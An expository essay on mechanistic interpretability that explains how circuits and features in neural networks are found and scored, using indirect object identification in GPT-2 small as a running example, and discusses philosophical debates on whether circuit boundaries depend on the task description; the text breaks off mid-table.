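# How circuits and features in neural networks are identified and told apart, with and without a task description

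## What a circuit is, and what it takes to count one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, and it examines the numbers inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. No engineer assigns a job to any particular part, so researchers have to look for the parts afterwards. They mostly report features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers usually start by choosing the behaviour. That leaves it unclear whether the circuit is a part of the network in the way a valve is a part of the heart, or whether its outline comes from the description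 of the behaviour they started with.

### Inside a transformer

A network's weights are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers those weights produce from a particular input, so they vary with the input. A neuron is a single position in a list of activations. Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and keep a running total, called the residual stream, at every token position.

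Each layer adds to that total twice. First come the attention heads, which work side by side; each head mixes information from other token positions into the current one. Then comes the MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which treats each position separately: it expands the vector into a much longer list of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and compresses the result back to the original length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a wide review of the field, write the total after layer L, with a normalisation step left out, as

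h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLP blocks. Since the total is a sum, whatever a head adds in layer 2 can still affect an MLP block in layer 9.

Researchers use this fact to redraw the network as a computation graph. The parts become nodes, and an edge joins two nodes wherever the output of one can reach the input of the other. The number of nodes depends on what researchers treat as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted nodes for five language models of two to four billion parameters. They found between 234 and 1,188 when they treated heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they treated individual MLP neurons as nodes.

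### Features and superposition

Many neurons do not stand for just one thing, which makes them inconvenient as the parts of a circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the circuits programme, describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also shows how the network mixes features between two layers. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by their windows above and wheels below, and the next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

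They named this superposition. The network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. A feature then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed weighting of many neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and gives three features directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the error. When two features are present, each reads 0.5, half its true value, so the arrangement works well only if features seldom occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a toy model of this sort, which compresses a list of features into fewer neurons and then rebuilds it. The more rarely each feature occurs, the more features the model packs in.

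Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not prove superposition. They also caution that a direction that tracks a concept may be only one of several places where the network represents it, even if intervening on that direction changes the model's behaviour.

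The word "feature" also has two uses that are easy to confuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's content (such as a curve or positive sentiment) and its vehicle (the neuron or direction that carries the content). Two networks can represent the same content with different vehicles, so anyone who claims that they "have the same feature" needs to specify which sense they mean.

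### From parts to circuits

In *Zoom In*, a circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weights that connect them from one layer to the next. This definition includes no task or score. The paper's best example is a curve detector. The weights into it from simpler curve detectors in the layer below form a curve themselves. They are positive where the smaller curves line up with the larger one and negative where they face the opposite way. Olah and colleagues could read a procedure for detecting curves from these weights, and they could get much the same result by setting weights by hand.

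Most later definitions include a behaviour. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computation graph whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. The circuit describes a mechanism, the organised process in the network that produces the behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and ties the circuit to a specific task or dataset. Adding a behaviour to the definition looks like a small change, but it creates problems in telling circuits apart, because a subgraph defined by a behaviour can only be as definite as that behaviour.

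Researchers decide which nodes belong to a circuit by intervening on them. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a node's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on some other input. Activation patching is more targeted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". The clean run uses this prompt and stores all the activations. The corrupt run uses an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the apple and the right answer is "John". The patch run uses the original prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's activation with its activation from the corrupt run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the model's preference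 for "Mary" shrinks, the head matters. Patching in the other direction, from clean to corrupt, tests whether the head's original activation is enough to restore the preference for "Mary".

### Scoring a circuit

To test a whole candidate circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour is left. The usual measure is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define it in this form:

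f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a score for the output, G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. For the Mary and John prompt, m could be the model's logit (its raw score) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". If m is 4.0 for the full network, 3.3 for the circuit alone, and 0.5 for the fully ablated network, then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers four fifths of the behaviour.

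The score f can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the circuit omits a head that pushes towards "John", its gap might be 4.7, which makes f 1.2. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the same published circuit can score above 100% or below 0%, depending on how one ablates. Makou and colleagues found that apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points when they let each selected component keep all its outgoing edges, not only those the search had selected. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and how one ablates the rest of the model.

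Besides faithfulness, Arora and colleagues test completeness by ablating the circuit itself and checking that the behaviour disappears. But more than one circuit in a network may do well on both tests. A second search of the same network could return another circuit that shares half its edges with the one above and also scores 0.8. The formula compares each circuit only with the full network, so it can't show whether the researcher has found two circuits or the same one twice.

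### Finding a part and counting parts

That last question is about individuation, which means determining what makes something one part rather than two, and when two findings are of the same part. Most technical work on circuits concerns identification, which means finding the parts, and the methods for this have become quite good.

Philosophers of biology have argued for longer about how to individuate mechanisms. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, notes that a mechanism's boundaries are often not the obvious ones. The mechanism of muscle contraction, for example, includes neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre's membrane and excludes much of what is inside it. Attention heads are a little like muscle fibres, in that the architecture gives them clear boundaries that a mechanism need not follow. Kaiser also considers drawing the boundary where interactions become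 weak, but objects that someone then has to choose how weak is weak enough. Circuit researchers face this choice whenever they set a cut-off on their scores. Li and Subramani, for example, keep the top 10% of nodes in their main results.

"Is it the same circuit?" can mean at least four things, and the answers need not agree.

To test whether a network uses the same parts on different examples of one task, Li and Subramani built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then collected the nodes that appeared in at least half of them. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, this common set covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. With neurons as nodes, it covered 3.9%. The high figure is weak evidence that these circuits are specific to a task, because much the same MLP blocks appear for every task. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, ablating another task's circuit hurt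 performance almost as much as ablating the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

One test of whether a circuit stays the same is to repeat the search on the same network and task. Makou and colleagues ran their search several times on a simple copying task and got circuits with different edges, but the circuits seemed to do the same job. Circuits differ more when the search method changes. Li and Subramani measured overlap by dividing the number of nodes two circuits share by the number found in either. Two methods for estimating a node's importance produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, while one of those methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits that overlapped by 0.56. By this measure, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

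Researchers can also draw circuits at different levels of detail, using heads and blocks, neurons, features, or pieces of the weight matrices, and they have to ask whether the results describe the same thing. Features usually come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split activations into many candidate features. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The parents") in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that about 200 MLP neurons give nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Their circuits were about a hundred times smaller when they counted neurons inside the MLP blocks than when they counted the entries of the blocks' output vectors, though the computation was the same. Researchers can't use overlap to compare a circuit of heads with a circuit of neurons, because the two have no nodes in common.

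Finally, researchers can compare circuits across networks. Olah and colleagues conjectured that analogous features and circuits form in different models. They had seen curve detectors in several image classifiers, but called their evidence anecdotal. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives more exact and less encouraging evidence from 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reach 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carries the answer, by a fixed threshold, has two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of this variation may come from the threshold, since a network close to it can cross it during further training without any change in accuracy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a network's circuits from its representations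 and from a researcher's interpretation of its computation, so two networks with different circuits may still match in another respect that matters.

### Whose boundaries?

These questions reflect a disagreement about what determines a circuit's identity. On a realist view, the network's own causal organisation determines it. The task helps researchers find the circuit, which would have the same boundaries if nobody had looked. Much of the field's vocabulary reflects something like this view. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors", which implies that each network has a definite set of them. Williams and colleagues call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition, and argue that researchers rarely defend it.

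On a task-relative view, a circuit has boundaries only for a given task description. Asking for its boundaries without specifying a task is like asking for the shortest route without naming a destination. Makou and colleagues come close to this view in their definitions, though not in their conclusions, by treating "circuit" as an operational term that depends on the method. According to Kaiser, the philosopher William Bechtel holds a similar view about biology, that scientists impose the boundaries of mechanisms to suit their explanatory purposes. Kaiser worries that if no boundary is real, the world seems to contain only parts and activities, with no fact about which of them make up a given mechanism.

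On a middle view, researchers choose the phenomenon, guided by their interests, but once they have fully specified it, the world determines what belongs to the mechanism. Kaiser attributes this position to Stuart Glennan and, more tentatively, to Carl Craver. It fits a principle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and that relevance to the phenomenon determines what the mechanism includes. For example, a physiologist can choose whether to study how a muscle contracts or how it produces heat, but not which molecules take part in contraction.

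The three views lead to different predictions about neural networks. If realism is right, searches that start from different descriptions of a behaviour should find the same parts, and so should methods that use no task. If circuits are task-relative, their boundaries should change whenever the description does, with no common structure underneath. On the middle view, the boundaries can change when the task changes, but not when it stays the same.

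This makes repeated searches especially awkward for the middle view. When searches on one task and one network return several different sets of edges, its defenders have to say that these are partial views of a single mechanism, and they need a test that could show they are wrong. Makou and colleagues propose running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others, and swapping internal activations between conditions to see whether the behaviour persists. To check that this test can detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow one rule after one cue and a different rule after another. In the six models where direct ablation had already shown that the two rules relied on different components, their pipeline found the difference.

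## How a task description enters standard circuit discovery

The most studied circuit in a language model picks "Mary" as the next word of the Mary and John prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found it, largely by hand, in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Later researchers automated one step of the procedure and kept the rest, so most circuits in the literature depend on the same kinds of choices.

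### One discovery from start to finish

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Each sentence names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, so the right completion is the other name. Their main score was the logit for the right name minus the logit for the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, but most of the remaining probability went to words that don't affect the score. The score therefore compares the two names but is a poor measure of how likely the model is to predict a name at all.

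Wang and colleagues also needed contrasting prompts, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over these prompts, computed separately for each template. This average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies. They didn't average over the IOI sentences because all of those repeat a name, and the average would have kept the repetition. Their choice of prompts had therefore already made spotting a repeated name part of the task and excluded expecting a name.

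Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's contribution only along chosen paths. Three heads in the later layers strongly raised the score through a direct path to the output. These heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lowered the score because they suppress whichever name they attend to. The team speculates that this helps the model hedge against confident mistakes.

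Next they asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary", and found four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to "John". These heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position matters more. They get the position from two kinds of head that are active at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", where previous token heads have recorded that "John" came just before.

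As a check, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together. To their surprise, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They added eight of these backup name movers, which brought the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes. With all heads outside the circuit knocked out, it reached 87% of the full model's score. It did worse on a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the resulting scores. For some sets of heads, the scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original score of 3.56.

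### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this kind of work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, with a dataset and a score; they choose the units that will serve as nodes; and they patch repeatedly to strip away whatever the behaviour doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works as follows:

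1. Start with the whole computation graph and a threshold τ.
2. Begin at the output node. Take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the contrasting prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than τ, delete it for good. Otherwise put it back.
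4. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then for each earlier node, until the search reaches the input.

Given sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits edges and on the score it uses. When Conmy and colleagues scored indirect object identification (IOI) by logit difference, ACDC missed the negative name mover heads because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

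ACDC has to run the model again for every edge, which is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Let a be what an edge carries on the clean prompt, a′ what it carries on the contrasting prompt, and m the score. Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge the attribution score

(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

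which is the change in the edge's value times the rate at which m responds to that value. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide the numbers for every edge at once. Researchers then average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values. The estimate is rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched the human-found circuits better than ACDC did overall.

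One source of error is that the gradient can be flat at the clean prompt even though m changes a good deal further along. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by blending the two prompts' input vectors in several proportions and averaging the gradient over the blends. They use five, so the score becomes

(a′ − a) × (1/5) × [sum of ∂m/∂a at the five blends]

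The method is called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, it found circuits at least as faithful as those from plain EAP.

All these methods judge edges one at a time. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) instead learns masks for all edges at once, with the model's own weights frozen. An edge with mask z, between 0 and 1, carries z·a + (1 − z)·a′, where a is its clean value and a′ its contrasting value. Training keeps the output close to the full model's while a second loss term pushes masks towards 0. The method then keeps the edges whose masks are above a cut-off such as 0.5. On a version of IOI with many templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. The paper also applies it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges.

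Some of these methods from 2022 to 2024 have stayed in use more than others. EAP-IG is still widely used. Li and Subramani used it in 2026, alongside a newer variant that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) also used it in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, and checked some results with plain EAP and exact edge patching. Edge Pruning is still used, partly as a second stage. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a team that started it from EAP-IG scores to make it converge faster. ACDC is too slow for large models, but reviews still cover it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits it with rediscovering circuits "without human intervention", which is true only of the third step, since a person still has to supply the prompts,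 the contrast and the score.

### A worked example with five edges

The contrasting value a′ appears in every one of these methods, and a small invented network shows how much depends on it. The network has three heads. R reports which name repeats, with 1 for John and −1 for Mary. G reports whether a name should come next, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. N is a name mover that multiplies the two, so N = R × G. All three heads also have an edge to the output, and the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is

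m = 3N + 0.2R

G's own edge to the output raises both names equally, so it cancels out of m. On the clean prompt about Mary, John and the apple, all three heads output 1 and m is 3.2.

Now take two contrasting prompts. In the giver contrast, the sentence ends "Mary gave an apple to", so R becomes −1, G stays at 1 and N becomes −1. In the no-name contrast it ends "John ate an apple very", which calls for a word like "quickly". There R stays at 1, while G and N both become 0. EAP multiplies each change by the gradient:

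| Edge | Gradient | Change (giver) | Score (giver) | Change (no-name) | Score (no-name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R → N | 3 | −2 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| G → N | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| N → output | 3 | −2 | −6 | −1 | −3 |
| R → output | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| G → output | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the researcher keeps every edge with an absolute score of at least 1, the giver contrast yields the circuit R → N and N → output, and the no-name contrast yields G → N and N → output. The two circuits share one of their three distinct edges, so their edge overlap is 0.33.

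Each circuit scores high on faithfulness under its own contrast. Under the giver contrast, ablating everything outside the giver circuit leaves m at 2.8, against 3.2 for the full network and −3.2 with every edge ablated, so faithfulness is 6.0 / 6.4, or 0.94. Under the no-name contrast, the same circuit's faithfulness is 0, because N now receives 0 from G and passes nothing on. The no-name circuit scores 1 under its own contrast and 0 under the giver contrast. If the researcher ablates with zeros and uses no contrasting prompt, every edge's value changes by −1, and the result is a third circuit containing R → N, G → N and N → output.

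The network, including its gradients, stayed the same across these searches. The giver circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", the no-name circuit explains why it produces a name at all, and both describe the wiring correctly. The example is therefore consistent with the middle view, on which a researcher must fully specify the phenomenon before the network can determine the circuit's boundary. A realist could also accept the example by treating the three-edge circuit as the real unit and the others as partial views of it. But neither can claim that "the circuit for completing this sentence" refers to a definite set of edges before someone chooses a contrast.

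*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds a similar effect in real models. It compares two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding random noise to its input vectors and swapping in similar words. The choice changed which IOI heads the search detected, but every detected head was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which is consistent with each method revealing only part of the circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends small changes to the prompt for exploring what each part tracks, and prompts that vary everything relevant for confirming a whole circuit.

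### Which choices belong to the task

A circuit can change for reasons unrelated to the task, so it helps to separate the choices that make up the task description from those that any method would need.

| Choice | In the IOI study | Without a task description |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 15 templates with two names, one repeated | Some inputs usually remain, but nobody selects them for one behaviour |
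| Contrast | The same templates with three unrelated names | Drops out |
| Score | Right name's logit minus the repeated name's | Drops out, or covers the whole output |
| Averaging | Over all the IOI sentences | Remains, over a broader set |
| Threshold | Which heads' effects count as large | Remains |
| Type of ablation | Average over the contrasting prompts | Remains, without values from a contrast |
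| Unit of analysis | Attention heads at particular token positions | Remains |

The task description proper consists of the inputs, the contrast and the score. Mueller and colleagues write that the contrasting input largely defines the task, and that the score does too. They point out that if the contrast replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, not simply producing the right name.

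The inputs also limit what researchers can find. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to design prompts that would confuse the model. They added a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. Both names then repeat, and GPT-2 small prefers the wrong one 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that could not have appeared in the original dataset.

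Any method that combines evidence from many inputs has to average somehow, but the task label decides which inputs go into the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the IOI circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many single prompts, with the middle half of the scores spanning as much as 50 percentage points. Rai and colleagues object that the standard workflow returns one circuit per dataset by construction, so if the model handles some examples differently, averaging merges the mechanisms. One team in the 2025 shared task resampled the training examples and dropped edges whose scores changed sign. Arad and colleagues report that this team's circuits came especially close to the full model's behaviour.

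Some types of ablation also depend on a task description. Setting activations to zero doesn't require one, but replacing them with values from a contrasting prompt makes the result depend on that contrast. Zero ablation still isn't neutral, because it affects which edges are included in the circuit. In the worked example it added the "expect a name" edge, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* makes the same point about the real IOI circuit.

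The remaining choices, the threshold and the unit of analysis, would have to be made even if no one had named a task. Wang and colleagues used attention heads as nodes and never intervened on the MLP blocks while tracing the circuit. Knocking out any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the behaviour, so a study with other units would have found a different circuit. If a circuit changes when researchers move the threshold or use neurons instead of heads, its boundary depends on the method, but that alone is not evidence that it depends on the task.

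### Scoring a method against a planted answer

With this many choices, researchers need a way to tell whether a method works. At first they compared its output with circuits people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues, who did this, concede that these hand-found circuits contain errors and exist only for tasks someone has already studied.

*Tracr* (2023) allows a cleaner test because it compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One such program outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are an "x". ACDC did badly on it when Conmy and colleagues patched in values from contrasting inputs, and perfectly when they used zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* traces the discrepancy to a single edge that carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in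 every input, so patching that edge changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the program needs. When the reference circuit matched the type of ablation, all three methods tested recovered it perfectly. So even this compiled network had two correct circuits, one for each type of ablation.

Compiled networks are also unrealistic, because most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits planned in advance. During training they copied a planned node's value from one input into a run on another, and rewarded the network for matching the planned algorithm's output after the same swap. They also swapped values at nodes outside the plan, and penalised any resulting change in the output. ACDC did well on these networks, EAP-IG was competitive with it,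 and plain EAP did poorly.

This training makes the answer key trustworthy by making the network simpler than natural ones. Its two parts together discourage spare routes, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A high score on InterpBench is therefore good evidence that a method can find the circuit when there is only one, but it doesn't show what the method does when there are several.

MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, mostly uses natural models, for which the correct circuit is unknown. It fixes the contrasting input for every example, uses each method to find circuits of ten sizes, and plots faithfulness against size. Its first score, the area under this curve, rewards circuits that do the task well and so favours leaving out parts like the negative name movers. Its second score, the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness, rewards matching the full model, including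 its mistakes. EAP-IG performed best on average on both scores.

MIB also tests whether methods can recover an IOI circuit planted in one network. Exact edge patching produced some of the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, but on the planted circuit it scored 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples. Hanna and colleagues had already warned that matching a reference circuit is no substitute for faithfulness.

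The benchmark's format comes close to assuming a single right circuit, although faithfulness alone doesn't require one. Each method's entry contains one circuit of each size for each task and model, so a researcher who found two separate circuits for IOI could enter only one of them, or their union. If two methods produced different circuits with equal scores, they would tie on the leaderboard.

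## Theoretical arguments that one network can support several computations

Two circuits with the same score on a benchmark can both be correct, because a single device can carry out two computations at once. Philosophers of computation illustrate this with a standard example that is much simpler than a transformer.

### A gate that computes both AND and OR

The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The gate outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. To read it as a logic gate, someone has to assign each voltage to 0 or 1. High is 1 and low is 0, but the middle voltage can be assigned to either.

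| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading if middle is 0 | Reading if middle is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1 | 1 |
| High | Low | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| Low | High | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0 | 0 |

If the middle voltage is read as 0, the gate computes AND. If it is read as 1, the gate computes OR. Both readings also work when an input is at the middle voltage. For example, a high and a middle input give a middle output, which is correct for AND (1 AND 0 = 0) and for OR (1 OR 1 = 1). A chain of hundreds of these gates would still have two consistent readings.

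Shagrir concludes that the gate's physical behaviour can't determine which of the two computations counts, since it is the same under both. That depends on the task the gate serves or on what its voltages stand for. If the gate controls a safe that should open only when two people turn their keys, AND is the computation that explains the safe's behaviour.

Gualtiero Piccinini replies that functional structure is enough to determine which computation the gate performs. The safe's bolt moves only at a high voltage, so middle and low voltages have the same effect on the rest of the mechanism, whatever anyone takes them to mean. Joe Dewhurst thinks the gate's physical structure alone is enough. On this view, the gate performs one computation, from three input voltage levels to three output levels, and people add the labels AND and OR later. A drawback is that two devices an engineer would call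 AND gates may perform different computations, because one distinguishes two voltage levels and the other three.

Dewhurst's reply, applied to a neural network, amounts to describing the network by its weights and activations. That description is unique but explains very little. Piccinini suggests looking at what later layers respond to, which works well if they all divide the levels into low and high in the same way. But if one later part treats the middle level as low and another treats it as high, the gate computes both functions. This may be common in transformers, where every later layer reads the same residual stream.

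### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

Sorting voltages into 0 and 1 is a simple case of mapping the states of a physical system onto the steps of an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out the requirements for such a map. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others, then assigns each variable a part of the network and a rule for reading the variable's value from that part's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a part always has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

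Their running example is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of items and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, so the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables, B1 for whether the first pair matches and B2 for whether the second does, and then compares them. Geiger and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand to do this. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

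max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1), max(0, x3 − x4), max(0, x4 − x3)

The first two neurons have equal values only when x1 = x2, so together they encode B1. The other two encode B2 in the same way.

An interchange intervention tests this map by using activation patching and comparing the result with the algorithm's prediction. For example, the answer for the input (1, 1, 1, 0) is no, because only the first pair matches. In a second run, on (0, 1, 0, 0), the second pair matches. The activations of the third and fourth neurons are copied from the second run into the first run. In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing B2 to "match", so the answer should become yes, and the network's answer does change to yes. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

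Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. An earlier study did not find groups of neurons that carried B1 and B2 in a network trained on the same task, but it found both variables after rotating the activation space, which means choosing new axes that are each a weighted mix of neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow researchers to re-encode the network's state with an invertible function before looking for the variables. They call this step a translation, and they propose that a system implements an algorithm only if some translation makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the system.

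This definition is permissive, as one of their own examples shows. In it, a circuit checks whether the first pair matches and stores the result where nothing uses it. Another component computes the final answer directly from all four items, and no component checks the second pair on its own. An observer can still recover B2 by comparing the stored result with the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is yes, the second pair must match too. So some translation turns this circuit into the two-comparison algorithm, even though "setting B1" in the circuit means replacing the function that computes the final answer. Geiger and colleagues grant that many people would deny that the circuit uses this algorithm.

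### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Decades ago, Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the worry that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if the mapping between them is loose enough. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for neural networks. Any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm for the same task if the map can be any invertible function. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different hidden activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output from some activation.

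If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can assign the algorithm's values to each pattern separately, like a lookup table. In that case, the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps between randomly initialized language models and an algorithm for indirect object identification, and interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100%. They also found good maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. Later in the models' training, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so training does bring the network closer to the algorithm, though accuracy alone can't show this.

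Sutter and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the maps have to be linear, as they are in most published work. But the conclusion then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly, which has exceptions. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form. They also write that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, which makes linearity a reasonable working assumption for those models.

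Another remedy is to test the map on new inputs. Suppose a child has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child really uses B1 and B2, they should also be able to match up and down arrows, because the same comparison works for them. A lookup table built from shapes and faces has no entries for arrows. Geiger and colleagues point to work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer altered questions correctly, such as a price comparison restated in Turkish lira.

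Generalisation tests rule out many contrived maps, but they reintroduce the task description, because someone has to decide that arrows belong to the same task as faces. Geiger and colleagues accept that, for one precisely delimited behaviour, it is hard to ask for more than their flexible definition provides. Their concession is a problem for the middle view that a fully specified phenomenon determines its mechanism. Defenders of that view would have to include the range of new inputs, and perhaps the permitted kind of map, in the specification.

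Excluding contrived maps does not rule out either reading of Shagrir's gate, because both use a simple cut-off. Testing new cases cannot separate them either, because both readings hold for every input. Restrictions can reduce the number of rival explanations, but experiments are needed to find out how many simple ones remain.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) answered this question for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained fully connected networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

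One search started with circuits. It ran every possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed and kept those that gave the right answer every time. For each of these circuits, it went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that each neuron could be computing, given a cut-off that sorts its activations into 0 and 1. A complete assignment of gates to neurons is one interpretation of the circuit.

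The other search started with algorithms. They wrote down logical formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, and not both", and looked for neurons that matched the formula's intermediate steps with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The paper gives full counts for two example networks:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
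| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
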